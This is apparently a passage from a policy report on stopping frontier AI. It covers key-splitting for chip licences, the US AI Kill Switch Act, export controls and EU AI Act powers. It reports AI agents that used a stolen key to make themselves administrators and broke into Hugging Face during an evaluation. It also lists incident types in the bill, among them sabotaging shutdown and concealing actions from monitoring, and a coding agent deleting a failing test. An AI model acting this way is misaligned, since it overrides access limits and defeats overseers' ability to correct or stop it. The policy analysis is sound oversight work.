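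The authority's private signing key is the scheme's most valuable target. A thief who copied it could issue licences for any chip, much as OpenAI's agents used Artifactory's stolen key to make themselves administrators. If the authority lost the key and had no backup, every chip would stop when its licence ran out.

Dividing the key among several holders reduces both risks. Suppose five organisations each hold a part, and any three can sign a licence together. If each part has an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets three is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. If two holders lose their parts, the other three can still sign licences.

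The holders could be different governments. This would fit the FlexHEG report's proposal that countries agree on the rules and update them through a secure multilateral mechanism. No single government could then switch off another country's chips, but three of the five could by refusing to sign. A political deadlock would also stop the chips, because licences expire unless enough holders agree to renew them.

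## Who may order a stop, and what must a provider be able to do?

The European Commission can require a company to take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market, but no US federal law written for AI gives any official a similar power. Federal law also doesn't require companies to be able to stop their models. The AI Kill Switch Act would create both the power and the requirement. Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in late November.

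### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is 50 million GPU-hours, or 20,000 GPUs running for about 104 days. If the price halved, a system whose computing had cost $150 million would be valued at $75 million and no longer be covered. The Department of Homeland Security could correct for this because it would have to update the definitions every year.

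The bill covers a company that operates such a system or a product built on one, offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith points out that the bill goes further than the state AI safety laws by including products built on a model. She expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold.

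The revenue condition counts revenue "from such technology", which could mean all of a company's covered systems or only the one in question. On the narrower reading, the bill would have exempted Anthropic's Fable 5 for all of 2026, because the model launched in June 2026 and had no revenue in 2025. A company that publishes open weights without hosting the model might also be exempt, although the department would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions.

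### The four capabilities

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain four technical capabilities. The table matches them to the mechanisms in earlier chapters.

| Required capability | Technical means | What the bill leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Abort replies in every engine and refuse new ones, or stop renewing leases | How fast, and on whose machines |
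| End users' access | Revoke keys in the account database, refuse requests at the gateway | Whether the company's own staff and research agents count as users |
| Suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" | Block the account, or use a classifier that recognises the pattern | How many innocent users a block on a pattern may catch |
| Shut the system down | Lock the weights, set the number of replicas to zero, end whatever still runs | Whether older checkpoints and derived models count |

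Under the bill, the department must consider requiring companies to be able to throttle their systems, but it could leave this out of its rule. Throttling is in a separate list of graduated measures, all of which the department has this choice about. Lieu's office describes the bill as requiring companies to be able to throttle, which is stronger than the text.

| Graduated measure | Technical means |
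|---|---|
| Throttle the inference rate | Cap the output per second in each engine |
| Throttle users' access | Cut each account's allowance |
| Throttle the compute | Run fewer replicas |
| Disable a capability | Withdraw a tool, or refuse requests on a subject |
| Suspend the system | Pause the engines with the weights still loaded |
| Move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version | Change the order of models in the gateway's failover list |

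Each way of throttling affects different people. If the hypothetical provider with 400 replicas cut them to 40, total output would fall by about 90 percent, but the customers it was trying to protect would wait in the same queue as the dangerous agent. A lower rate limit on the agent's account would be more precise, but it would have to be very low to slow agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

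### What the rule would have to settle

The bill sets no time limit for a stop. OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a research job in 35 seconds, but in July the company took nine days to find and shut down the last checkpoint of one model family. A company's lawyers could argue with the department about whether a "technical capability" to shut down means doing it in seconds or in days. The department could set a time limit in its rule. It would also have to publish voluntary technical standards for shutting systems down, but those might appear three months after the rule.

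Another gap is that the bill requires a company to be able to stop inference of its technology but doesn't specify whether this includes copies on partners' machines. A large cloud partner might meet the three conditions itself and have its own duty to stop the copies it runs. A smaller partner wouldn't meet them, so the developer would need a contract that lets it demand a stop. A strict reading of the bill would also cover the Pentagon's closed networks, where Anthropic has no means of shutting down its model.

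In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used a similar threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of a model's training, the model and its derivatives. The duty covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, which made it realistic but left shutting down other copies to someone else. Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2026 he ordered a panel of experts to draft a safety guide and consider a kill switch as one option, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026).

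The federal bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, with no exception for emergencies. This is sensible for a missing log entry, but a company might also be able to claim a technical defect if a stop failed because three replicas never received the order.

### From the order to the courts

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The process would be:

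1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and orders action proportionate to the incident.
2. The company carries out the order. As soon as practicable, it also preserves the weights and telemetry (operating data), notifies operators and users where it can, and confirms to the Secretary that it has complied.
3. The department verifies this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
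4. The Secretary reports the incident and the order to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
6. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

Verification is one of the bill's better features, because an inspector could check the company's confirmation against the GPU memory still in use. Preserving the weights keeps evidence and allows the model to return to service, but someone has to guard them. The duty to preserve telemetry would achieve less where customers have zero-retention contracts, because the provider may already have discarded their text.

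For most violations, the Secretary could impose a fine of up to $2 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The maximum for violating the emergency provisions is $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its systems, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. But a company that earns $100 million a day from one model ($36.5 billion a year) would lose five times as much by obeying a full shutdown as by paying the fine. The two losses are equal when the model earns $7.3 billion a year. For the largest companies, the clause that lets the Secretary refer a case to the Attorney General is probably the stronger threat, since defying a court has consequences beyond a daily fine.

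### Would the bill have covered the July break-in?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face and the government's use of export law against Fable 5, but the bill as written might not have covered either event.

A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It must also involve at least one of four things:

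- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The agents' conduct in July fits the last item well, but it began in an evaluation, and the bill excludes testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to this exclusion and notes that the breach involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was available to customers, so the testing exclusion is the greater obstacle to applying the bill.

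A lawyer for the department could argue that the test didn't extend beyond the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's live service wasn't one. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and that the agents were still working on the test's tasks. Congress could settle this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

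Timing may explain the mismatch. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the incident can't have shaped the draft.

Fable 5 fits even less well. Researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards, but a model that answers a request it should have refused isn't obviously pursuing a goal of its own, and the researchers' work may count as red-teaming. The Secretary can use the emergency power only after finding that an incident has already occurred, although one supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe.

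Even a clearly covered incident might reach the department late, because a company would have 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. That deadline is suitable for learning from accidents, but the department would need an earlier warning to stop one in progress.

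### The powers governments already have

The Commerce Department hasn't published its legal basis for the Fable 5 order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the order most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover technology as well as goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to restrict access to an AI model.

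How well the law fits depends on what the department was controlling. It fits model weights most clearly, but customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, which would justify restricting some of the model's outputs. A ban on all foreign use is the most doubtful, because export rules haven't traditionally applied to the remote use of software. In January the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access.

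Cutting off the electricity is no easier legally. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If the company didn't act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts. Officials also might not know which building to cut off, and in two recent events data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. The paper also criticises current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

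The EU can act more directly: since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of its AI Act has let the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Next Web reported in September that outsiders couldn't tell whether the Commission had used this power, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about it. The power concerns the EU market, so a model could keep running elsewhere. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI says the model behind the July intrusion was never on the market, so even its duty to report the incident to the AI Office is in doubt.

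Article 14 of the same Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state. This safe-state requirement, which the US bill lacks, is useful because stopping an agent halfway through a job can do damage. But the EU has postponed these requirements, along with the logging duty for the same systems, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

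| Measure | Who can order or press the stop | What it stops | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Foreign access, and in practice everyone's in June | In force, with their reach over AI untested |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered system, or some users' access to it | Bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | In force |
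| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | One high-risk system | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| SB 1047 | The developer | Training, and the models it controls | Vetoed in 2024 |

### The case for a statute

Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to stop a dangerous model, and he calls the use of export law against Fable 5 awkward. In August he added that the best closed models were already hacking other companies without permission (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Moran argues on grounds of stewardship that people should keep the ability to control the technology they build.

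Rozenshtein, writing before Lieu introduced the bill, also wanted Congress to act. He described the Fable 5 order as a letter without standards that rested on disputed facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the flaw made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. A statute with a defined process would at least establish who has to prove what.

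The bill doesn't limit the Commerce Department's powers, though, so a future administration could still use the letter, an awkward method with looser standards, instead of an order that it must report to Congress.

Requiring companies to maintain a way to stop their models is easier to defend than giving officials the power to order a stop. A company that has built and tested a stop mechanism can use it within seconds of deciding to, with or without an official's involvement. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that result doesn't show how many want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when companies use it.

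### Thierer's objections

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power in time to deal with a cyber intrusion. The July incident supports him, because Hugging Face had dealt with the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. His point is weaker when an incident lasts for weeks or a company refuses to act.

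He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the rule requires and stop competing to do better. This is a real danger when the duty is as vague as it is now. The bill requires no drills, and it requires verification only after an order, so a company could comply and still discover in an emergency that its stop doesn't work. A time limit and regular tests would answer much of this objection, but they would also add to the cost, which Bhargava expects to provoke opposition.

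Thierer warns that the bill could put American companies at a disadvantage, since US law doesn't govern Chinese systems. He compares AI with commercial drones, where he blames years of approvals and paperwork for the US falling behind China. The comparison seems strained, because the bill requires no approval before a company releases a model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies to Thierer that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", arguing that customers will trust agents with more important work if someone can stop them. Some evidence supports this, as Bhargava reports that companies already ask for kill-switch terms in their contracts with AI vendors.

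Thierer's last objection, for which he cites the First Amendment, is that any government switch over a communications technology is dangerous if someone abuses it. According to Reason, a proposed "internet kill switch" failed in 2010, partly over fears that it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. The new bill, by contrast, gives officials no switch of their own. They would order the company to act, and its staff would carry out the order, so there would be no government control system for an attacker to seize.

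### Who decides, and on what grounds

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when a stop is justified. The bill names the person who decides but is much less clear about the grounds, since its definition of a loss-of-control scenario requires no minimum harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program might qualify, and if so, the Secretary could find a covered incident at almost any large provider.

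Recent government conduct gives grounds for this worry. The Brennan Center notes that a federal judge found the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. It adds that the Fable 5 order raised questions about whether the same feud had played a part. Under the bill, an order could also suspend individual users whom the Secretary had identified as likely to break the law or a company's terms of service. The order would have to follow a covered incident and be proportionate, but the bill defines an incident so broadly that these conditions would give an unpopular user only modest protection.

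Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but only based on a third-party assessment and with protection against political favouritism. The bill requires no outside assessment. The Secretary would decide any request to reconsider the Secretary's own order, and the information companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. The order also has no expiry date. One remedy would be to let it lapse after a week unless a court renewed it. The government could still act within minutes, but it would have to justify a long shutdown to an independent court.

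### Disruption and false assurance

A stop can harm people who have nothing to do with the incident. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* criticizes the Fable 5 order for cutting off British users without warning, and warns that depending on technology a foreign government can withdraw by letter risks national security. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that kill switches would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and that regulators should focus on testing, secure design and resilience.

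Those measures are worth having, but none of them stops a model that has already gone wrong. The bill requires the department, when it writes the rule, to consider the risk to infrastructure and whether to require backups. With a backup, a hospital could switch to an earlier version of the model instead of losing its booking system. This works if the fault is in the newer model, but not against an agent with a harmful plan.

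An order to one company also achieves less when an agent can switch to another provider's model. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen adds that the program around a model, called the harness, can be as short as 20 or 30 lines and can run anywhere on the internet. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That is true if the harness could be anywhere, but in many incidents the agent's operator is known and someone can revoke the agent's credentials.

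An official therefore has to know where an incident is before ordering anything. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) recommends finding out where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. The party in control may be a cloud company, a network operator or the owner of a data centre. The bill lets the Secretary give orders only to a covered company, so it would be of little use against an agent running open weights on a rented server.

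### Prospects in Congress

Lieu wants the House to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January, because otherwise he will have to introduce it again. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which gives him more influence over the agenda. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that a Republican senator was preparing his own version, but that senators expected none of the AI bills then before them to advance.

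Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Kill switches have support in both parties, although some Senate Republicans oppose them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and Democrats couldn't override a veto alone because that takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

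They also have to agree among themselves. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no consensus on which proposals a final law should include, or on whether federal rules should replace state ones. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from going further. Without such a restriction, California would be free to adopt its own shutdown duty.
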